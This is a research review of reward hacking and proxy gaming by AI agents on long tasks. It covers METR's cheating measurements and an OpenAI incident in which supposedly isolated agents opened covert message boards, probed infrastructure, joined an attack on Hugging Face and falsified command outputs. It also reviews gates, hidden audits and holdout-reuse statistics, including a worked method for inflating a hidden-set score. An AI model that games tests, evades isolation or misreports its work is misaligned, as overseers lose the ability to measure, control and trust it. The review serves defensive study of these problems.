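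The study also makes it more plausible that one added instruction changed how AIDE² agents behave. On a programming contest problem, agents told to prefer bold changes averaged 571,927 on held-out cases, compared with 511,544 for agents told to take small, well-tested steps. The two instructions were almost the same length. But on the game 2048, irrelevant text about afternoon light and birdsong also lowered scores (p = 0.037). Liang and colleagues found that this text had no overall effect across the six tasks, so the 2048 result may well be due to chance.

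## Observations of frontier agents on long tasks

Evaluators and AI companies have watched frontier agents work on single tasks for hours or days. Their records include longer runs and more serious exploits than most controlled experiments, but nobody collected them to study how gaming changes with run length. The agents also often see no score until they finish, so a run can last for days with little selection on a proxy score. Run length may therefore be a poor measure of how long an agent has optimised for the proxy.

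METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in June 2025 that gaming was common even when the prompt forbade it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints the rates under five versions of a prompt:

| Addition to the prompt | Gaming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
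| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts per prompt. If that was the sample size, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the gap between 80% and 95% about a third of the time. The request to use intended methods may therefore have had no effect.

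### Three time horizons for one model

A year later, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

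| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 4 honest successes, 6 honest failures and 10 cheats. Its success rate is 20% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 40% if they are discarded. If the agent had been unable to cheat, it might have succeeded in anywhere from 20% to 70% of attempts, depending on how many of the 10 tasks it cheated on it could have solved honestly. Discarding cheats gives the right answer only if cheating is unrelated to whether the agent could have succeeded. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck,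 discarding those attempts overstates its ability.

Time horizons magnify these differences. If an agent's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles, raising that rate by 10 points at every length doubles the horizon, and raising it by 40 points multiplies the horizon by 16.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheats left no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The lowest estimate depends on how well METR detected cheating and assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so other instructions might have produced a different horizon.

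The missing data may also point to a link between cheating and task length, since it implies that METR flagged every attempt at those long tasks as cheating. But METR doesn't report separate cheating rates for short and long tasks, so this is not enough to establish a trend.

Cheating also makes models harder to compare. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but counting cheats as successes would raise its estimate more than twentyfold. If newer models cheat more, METR's usual rule of counting cheats as failures could make progress on long tasks look slower than it is, and counting them as successes could make it look faster.

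METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Harder tasks and longer runs

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability. Some agents that should have been isolated began exchanging messages, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

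OpenAI's technical report says that the agents rarely gave up and often turned to less legitimate methods as they continued. The tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some of these tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. If that estimate is right, models must have found correct answers to at least 8% of the tasks some other way, because only 22% remain unsolved. OpenAI's scoring didn't check how models reached their answers, so some apparently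 honest successes may have been proxy gaming. The developers' estimate could also be too high.

OpenAI gave agents different limits on how much text they could produce while reasoning. Agents with higher limits were more likely to probe their test environment and join the message board. Neither report measures gaming by run length directly, but this comparison comes closest. It is better evidence than comparing runs that happened to be long or short, because OpenAI set the limits.

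It still doesn't establish that later steps are riskier, because an agent that runs longer has more chances to find the message board even if the chance at each step stays the same. An agent that was still running on July 11 could also find a much busier board than one that had finished on July 8. OpenAI doesn't state whether agents with different limits had the same tasks and started at the same time.

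Comparing runs by their actual length would be more misleading, because agents finish solvable tasks early. Suppose agents work for 2 hours on solvable tasks, with a 0.1% chance of joining the board each hour, and for 20 hours on impossible tasks, with a 2% chance each hour. Agents would join in about 0.2% of the short runs and 33% of the long runs. If they also worked for 20 hours on solvable tasks, they would join in only 2% of those runs, so most of the difference comes from the type of task, not the length of the run.

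### Spread among agents

METR's investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so these numbers don't give an overall gaming rate. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

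The board had 53 active agents after three hours and 76 after six. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new groups of agents on July 10 and 11, so the growth partly reflects how many agents were running. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them shared a working method. That timing strongly suggests that information spread through the board, and METR could often trace messages from one agent to another. But the investigators had no comparable group of agents without access to the board, whereas Vaid's randomised experiments included a group that saw no cheat.

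Agents also continued each other's work. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of other agents. The newcomer's own step count would leave out the searching it inherited, so for agents that share results, optimisation length has to include the whole group's work.

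The behaviour also returned after OpenAI removed the agents' original channel. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the service that had hosted the agents' earlier message board, which erased the old messages. It restarted the evaluations on July 7, and by the next afternoon agents that could not have read those messages were communicating again by another method. Training may have taught them to look for such channels, since the research model had trained while an earlier board existed. Alternatively, the similar tasks and tools they were given could have led them to the same idea without any learned habit.

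### What the agents wanted

Investigators could observe the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, but had to infer motives from them. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. A language model labelled each agent's motives from its transcript and could assign more than one. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 received both labels. It labelled the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the model that assigned them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models involved in the incident.

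The agents were interested in the scorer partly because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI was not running. Much of their later activity was therefore an attempt to satisfy an imagined proxy, and they had no score from which they could learn of their mistake.

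Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. This is hard to explain if each agent only wanted a high score for itself, although several of those agents thought they had already lost their chance of one. OpenAI suggests that training with an official collaboration tool taught the models to cooperate. METR did not investigate this explanation.

The transcripts are not fully reliable, because at least 96 of about 1,300 contain command outputs that agents falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out better-hidden cases.

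### Changes during training

OpenAI's review of earlier training comes closer to measuring the effect of longer optimisation. Researchers read the models' past reasoning and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one more elaborate case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library by testing its behaviour instead gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward.

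In one training run, agents tried to probe the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often. The rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant in one run, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A simple gaming rate would not have shown that change.

OpenAI chose these runs because of what happened afterwards, so they are not a fair sample of its training. Runs in which cheating stayed flat would have been less likely to lead to an incident and a review. The report also doesn't state whether the mix of tasks, or the number with broken tools, changed during training.

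Rogero also cites a similar training result from OpenAI and Apollo Research. When the model o3 believed that human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, it increasingly favoured the grader as training went on.

Rogero also writes that OpenAI didn't know about the improvised communication until a system crash in early July, but OpenAI's report contradicts this. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and prohibited internet access around May 26, and staff investigated an alert on June 27 but decided not to stop the evaluation. Incident responders did not understand its significance until later. Long runs can therefore continue to reward an exploit even after someone notices it.

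None of these records isolates the effect of length. The longer tasks in METR's time-horizon test also differ from the shorter ones in other ways. In ExploitGym, run length varies with task difficulty and with how many other agents are active. Over training, the model itself changes. Agents also differ in what they can learn about their scoring, since some of METR's tasks accept intermediate submissions, while the ExploitGym agents had to guess how the scorer worked.

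OpenAI could separate some of these factors using its existing logs. It could compare attempts at the same task by the same model, launched at the same time with different limits, and record the step at which each agent first probed its environment. The comparison would have to include agents that never found the board.

### Case reviews and user reports

Rogero's review reports several other high rates of gaming, but they measure different things. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark in about 80% of attempts, a figure that includes unsuccessful tries. Cursor, which makes coding software, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful repairs as the result of retrieving a known solution. The review gives no run lengths for either result, so they show how common gaming can be but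 not how it changes during longer runs.

The review also finds no consistent relationship between capability and gaming. In Cursor's tests, more capable models generally gamed more, except among GPT models. The same was true in ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models. In *SpecBench*, more capable models gamed less. Comparing an older model on short tasks with a newer one on long tasks could therefore overstate or understate the effect of task length on gaming.

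*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the Reward Hacking in the Wild project, presents 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving outside evaluations. The reports come from sources such as GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, and a language model assigned them to categories. The model labelled only 217 reports (6.0%) as reward hacking, 87 as metric spoofing and 45 as test tampering. A report can have several labels, so between 217 and 349 reports (6% to 10%) have at least one of these three. The most common category is overeagerness, at 43%.

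These figures are shares of complaints and can't be converted into rates of gaming, because the corpus leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong and doesn't include their number. If reports doubled while use tripled, the number of reports per session would fall by a third. Users are also more likely to report a deleted database than a program that quietly passes weak tests, because successful gaming looks like good work. The project labels 3.4% of the incidents as severe, but that figure depends on which incidents people post.

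The corpus is still useful for finding kinds of failure that benchmarks omit, and individual reports may include how long an agent had been working. To estimate how often these failures occur, researchers need a sample that also includes uneventful sessions. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, examined such a sample of real coding conversations and, according to Rogero, found severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight in nearly 2% of them. With the number of agent steps in each conversation, researchers could check whether that share rises in longer sessions on similar tasks.

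## Trials of measures to keep a long run reliable

Developers have tried to make long runs more reliable by asking the agent to review its own work, improving the tests it can see, or changing the rule for which updates the loop keeps. Trials of these changes have to measure true performance as well as gaming, because an agent that never changes anything has a gaming rate of zero.

### Asking the agent to review itself

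Zhao and colleagues tested self-review in their 100-step study of GPU kernels and contest problems. During a review, the model reads the history of the search, including code changes and visible scores, and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If the model suspects gaming, the software adds its criticism to later prompts. The tests and the selection rule stay the same. Three settings triggered reviews at random after a fixed share of steps, and another triggered one whenever the visible score reached a new best. The rates below are averages over three models:

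| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernel gaming rate | Contest gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It is hard to see why about 15 reviews per run should help with kernels when 10 or 20 do not. Chance would rarely produce a 17-point drop if the 387 runs behind each kernel rate were independent, but they cover only 43 kernels, and runs on the same kernel tend to turn out alike. The contest rates are even less certain because they come from only ten problems. Overfitting to the visible contest cases may also leave nothing suspicious in the code for a reviewer to find.

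The paper doesn't report real speed-ups or hidden contest scores for each setting, so the effect on true performance is unknown. For example, if 78 of 100 kernels had false speed-ups and 15 had real ones, reviews that removed 19 of the false ones would lower the gaming rate to 59%. The number of kernels with real speed-ups could rise to 34 if the agent found them for those 19 instead, or stay at 15 if it gave up on those kernels.

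### Adding tests that the agent can see

Zhao and colleagues also extended the visible tests in *SpecBench*, which normally cover only single features. They first added tests of feature combinations, then more tests that were about as difficult as the hidden ones. They kept the hidden tests the same.

When Zhao and colleagues added combination tests, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9. Richer tests increased the gap by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed it on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help an agent that could already build the combinations but had no reason to. They suggest that the compiler got worse because the extra tests imposed conflicting requirements on closely connected code.

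These results are also gaps rather than true scores, and adding harder visible tests can shrink a gap without improving the program. If a program passes every visible single-feature test and 60% of the hidden combination tests, its gap is 40 points. Adding an equal number of combination tests to the visible suite lowers its visible score to 80% and its gap to 20 points, without any change to the code. The SQL task's hidden suite is so small that a 26-point change is about three tests in a single program.

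The compiler result is easier to interpret because a visible score can't exceed 100%. If the compiler's visible score was already close to that limit, the gap could grow by 25 points only if the hidden score fell by about as much, which would mean the added tests made the compiler worse.

### A hidden audit with a one-bit answer

Self-written tests failed badly in the Atari experiments of Guo and colleagues, who also tested a remedy called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). The agent still writes tests and uses them for debugging, but they no longer decide which version the loop keeps. One round works as follows:

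1. The agent submits a new program and a new set of its own tests. The software rejects the submission if it fails basic validity checks.
2. The software runs the agent's tests and records the self-score for later analysis.
3. It runs the current program and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden games, the *audit*. These games are separate from the ones that measure final performance.
4. If the current program averages b on the audit and the candidate averages c, the software accepts the candidate when c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|). Here δ is a small absolute allowance for error and ρ is a relative one.
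5. After an acceptance, the candidate's program and tests replace the current ones. After a rejection, the software restores both the old program and the old tests.
6. The agent learns only whether the software accepted the candidate. It sees neither the audit games nor the scores.

The team compared SEAL with several other gates on Breakout. One allowed only edits that strengthened the tests. Another required the program to beat a trivial player, and a third used the agent's own tests but restored the old version after a rejection. A final variant was SEAL with the audit scores revealed to the agent after a rejection. The table gives the average real score of the final program over three runs:

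| Model | No gate | Stronger tests only | Beat a trivial player | Own tests with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
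| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL raised the average real score from 9.1 to 21.5, but it didn't make the agents' own tests more trustworthy. GPT-5.5 still gave its own program a perfect score, although the program scored about half as much as a human player.

Revealing the audit scores reduced the average to 15.4. Doubao accounts for more than half of that drop, and its three SEAL runs varied widely, with a half-range of 26 points. SEAL did better with hidden scores for five models and equally well for the sixth. Hiding the scores therefore probably helps, but three runs per model are too few to tell how much.

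### How much of the benefit comes from rollback

The gates in that comparison didn't all get the same number of proposals, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller one that fixed the number. It used four models:

| Gate | Final score | Loss from peak | Rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Own tests with rollback | 13.9 | 0.5 | 4 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

Adding the loss to the final score gives peak scores between 14.4 and 15.8, so all three methods found programs of similar quality. The runs without a gate then overwrote their best programs. Rollback based on the agent's own tests recovered 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL gained, and the hidden audit added the other 1.5. But in the larger comparison, self-tested rollback was hardly better than no gate. The evidence that keeping old versions helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much the audit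 adds.

On three other games, SEAL improved the final score in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. It can't make up for an agent's failure to find a good strategy, and two models still lost every point at Pong.

An audit can also rank programs wrongly. In one longer Breakout run, the second accepted program raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL rejected all 19 later candidates, which prevented further damage but left the developer with the worse of the two accepted programs.

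The allowance for error also lets small losses accumulate over a long run. With a 5% allowance, ten accepted updates could each reduce the audit score by 5%, for a total loss of 40%. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best version accepted so far, preferably on newly measured scores.

### A gate on what the agent remembers

*Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents VALVE, a system that applies a gate to an agent's written memory. The agent repairs bugs in a software project while the model's weights stay fixed. It attempts each bug three times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the model compares them and writes up to six short lessons for later use.

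The software tests these lessons together on a fixed panel of 50 hidden tasks, with three attempts per task. It adds them to the memory only if they raise the success rate on the panel by at least 2 percentage points. A separate set of 100 tasks measures true performance and does not affect whether the lessons are added.

The researchers ran three models on four projects, with about 1,000 bugs per project. The table shows the change in success rate from the start to the end of a run, and the drop from the highest point along the way, both in percentage points:

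| Model | Change, no gate | Change, VALVE | Drop from peak, no gate | Drop from peak, VALVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +1.2 | +6.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +8.2 | +19.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.5 | +19.6 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| Average | +0.9 | +14.9 | 6.1 | 1.5 |

Unlike SEAL on Breakout, VALVE also reached higher peaks, probably because bad lessons interfere with all later work. Without the gate, the agents accumulated 4,446 lessons across all 12 runs, compared with 396 under VALVE. The gate increased the average running time from 51 hours to 122. The study shows that a gate can stop harmful updates from accumulating, but it doesn't report a gaming rate, so it doesn't show how well a gate stops deliberate exploits.

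### What VALVE guarantees

The simplest guarantee limits the number of accepted updates. Each one must raise the recorded panel score by at least 2 points, and the score can't exceed 100%. A run that starts at 60% can therefore accept at most 20 updates, however long it lasts. The proof requires the software to keep the recorded score of the current memory instead of measuring it again.

A second theorem limits the harm that any accepted update can do to true performance. It allows proposals to depend on earlier verdicts, but the panel must be a random sample of the tasks that matter, and the developer must fix the maximum number of proposals in advance. The required panel size depends on the largest loss the developer would tolerate from one update. Li and colleagues calculate these sizes for 95% confidence and 60 proposals:

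| Largest loss from one accepted update | Tasks needed, up to 3 acceptances | Tasks needed, up to 7 acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | 136 |
| 5 points | 142 | 239 |
| 2 points | 235 | 396 |

The experiments used only 50 tasks. With that number and up to seven acceptances, the same formula guarantees only that no accepted update loses more than about 27 points, which is of little practical use. The calculation also assumes that each accepted update gained 5.8 points on the panel, which was typical, rather than the required minimum of 2. Some runs made up to 85 proposals, which would require an even larger panel.

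The 2-point threshold is also smaller than the measurement error. The researchers estimate a variance of 0.025 for the difference on one task, so the average over 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.025/50), or 2.2 points. An update with no effect would pass about 19% of the time. But the gate accepted about 8% of proposals, and the average proposal lowered the panel score by 0.6 points, so many proposals were probably slightly harmful.

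VALVE performed well despite these weak guarantees. With Claude on one project, the final success rate was 80.0% without a panel, 85.0% with a panel of 10 tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. There was only one run at each size, but the results suggest that a panel can help even when it is far too small for a proof.

### Why hidden tests wear out

Even a one-bit answer reveals something about the hidden tests. The agent's next candidate can depend on that answer, and after enough rounds the candidates may fit those particular tests.

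For candidates that don't depend on earlier results, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a standard calculation. Let n be the number of hidden tests, k the number of candidates and ε the largest acceptable error in a measured pass rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, gives

Pr(any of the k errors exceeds ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

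Setting the right-hand side to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. One fixed candidate then needs about 740 tests, and 100 fixed candidates need about 1,660. The number of tests grows slowly because k, the number of candidates, appears inside a logarithm.

If each candidate can depend on earlier answers, the calculation has to cover every candidate that the agent might have submitted, one for each possible history of answers, as in the limit that Bertran and colleagues derived. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that k bits of feedback allow up to 2ᵏ different histories. Over 100 rounds, the number of possible candidates is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹, or just under 2¹⁰⁰. Replacing k with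 2¹⁰⁰ in the formula gives

n = [ln(2/0.05) + 100 × ln 2] / 0.005 ≈ 14,600

An agent can use such feedback to inflate its score on the hidden set. Suppose the set has 1,660 yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows none of the answers submits 99 random answer sheets. For each sheet, it learns only whether more than half of the answers were right. It then reverses every sheet that fell short and, for its hundredth submission, gives the most common answer to each question across the 99 sheets. This submission will score about 58% on the hidden set, but only 50% on new questions. The 8-point error exceeds the limit that 1,660 questions would guarantee for candidates fixed in advance. With 14,600 questions, the same method would score only about 53%.

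These test-set sizes are worst-case guarantees and don't predict how quickly an ordinary agent will overfit. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in real submissions to a Kaggle competition, although a deliberate attack quickly made the usual leaderboard inaccurate. Like the limit from Bertran and colleagues, the guarantees also require the tests to be a random sample of the cases that matter, so even 14,600 tests would not reveal failures on a kind of case that all of them leave out.

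### Making the tests last longer

Revealing less lets a smaller test set last longer. If the loop in the example stops after seven acceptances, there are far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, because most answers must be rejections. By the same calculation, the loop then needs about 5,450 tests instead of 14,600. Allowing an error of 10 points instead of 5 cuts either number to a quarter.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method uses the same idea. It reveals a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its error stayed small in the deliberate attack. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which compares the visible and hidden scores. If the scores are close, it only confirms this, and if they differ, it adds random noise to its answer. The hidden set can then support a very large number of checks, provided the agent doesn't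 overfit too often.

Parallel branches use up hidden tests faster. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample size the Ladder requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. Branches that share an audit are similar to these accounts, so a developer should count the audit's answers to all of them together.

### What to log and when to refresh the tests

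These results suggest what a developer should record during a long run, in a log that the agent can't read:

- Every candidate, with its parent, its own tests and any memory or weights that changed. Without the complete state, a rollback can leave part of a bad update in place.
- The visible and hidden scores of the candidate and the current version on the same cases. The gap alone can't distinguish a worse program from harder visible tests.
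- Every verdict and any other information about the hidden tests that reached the agent, so that the developer can count how much feedback the set has provided.
- Exploits that reviewers find in the code, including those in rejected candidates, with the step at which each first appeared.
- Repeated scores of an unchanged version, which show how much results vary by chance.

The feedback count determines when a guarantee runs out. For an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, a set of 5,000 tests supports 30 rounds of one-bit feedback followed by one more candidate, while a set of 1,000 supports only one such round. A developer who plans 100 rounds can use one large set or replace a smaller one on a schedule:

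| Schedule for 100 rounds | Tests to run per candidate | Tests to write in total |
|---|---|---|
| One set throughout | 14,600 | 14,600 |
| New set every 25 rounds | 4,480 | 17,900 |
| New set every round | 1,660 | 165,900 |

Each schedule gives the same overall guarantee. Replacing the tests more often means each decision takes fewer resources to run, but it requires more new tests. It also lets a run continue beyond the planned number of rounds.

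Some systems collect new test data as they work. In *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026), a self-rewriting agent includes a program that forecasts the effects of proposed edits. The system replaces this forecaster only if the new version does better on results collected after it was created, which it could not have been fitted to. In 19 of 28 such comparisons on coding tasks, the new version had a lower forecasting error.

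Most developers lack the resources for thousands of hidden tests, so they also need a warning sign. A 2015 news release, *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem*, notes that users of a reusable hidden set could get a warning when it was nearly exhausted. A simpler method is to keep a second hidden set that isn't used to accept updates, and to check the agent's score on it occasionally. If both sets contain 1,000 tests drawn in the same way and the pass rate is near 80%, chance would seldom produce a difference of more than 3.5 percentage points. If the agent's score is higher by more than that on the set used to accept updates, this suggests that the agent has begun to fit that set, and the developer should replace the set.

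Developers should also replace the tests immediately if the agent gains access to them or a reviewer finds an exploit that passes them. They should then rescore the saved versions on the new tests, because the loop may have accepted earlier versions that passed the old tests in the same way.

### When to roll back and when to stop

A developer should reject a candidate if its hidden score is lower than the current version's by more than the normal variation between repeated measurements. If the loss is discovered only later, the run should return to the last version that still does well on new tests. If an exploit caused the loss, the run should return to a version from before the exploit appeared, even if a later version has a higher score. The rollback should cover the agent's tests, memory and conversation history as well as the program, because in the experiments with planted cheats,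 agents often copied exploits they could still read, even after an audit had rejected them.

If the hidden score has not improved for many rounds while the visible score keeps rising, that is a better reason to stop the run than a widening proxy gap.

A long series of rejections also limits how often the agent can plausibly be producing real improvements that the gate would accept. If every proposal has the same chance p of being such an improvement, the chance of n rejections in a row is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, because the gate may also accept some proposals that are not real improvements. After 19 rejections, values of p above about 15% are implausible at the 95% level, and in general the limit is roughly 3/n. A developer can weigh the cost of another round against the expected benefit at that rate. SEAL's rule also accepts candidates that are no worse, so the 19 rejections in the Breakout run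 suggest that the agent rarely produced a candidate that was even as good.

The run should also stop when its hidden tests have provided all the feedback planned for them and the developer has no new hidden tests. To report the final result, the developer needs a separate set of tests that has influenced neither the updates nor the choice of the final version. About 740 randomly chosen tests, used only once, are enough to measure that version's pass rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.
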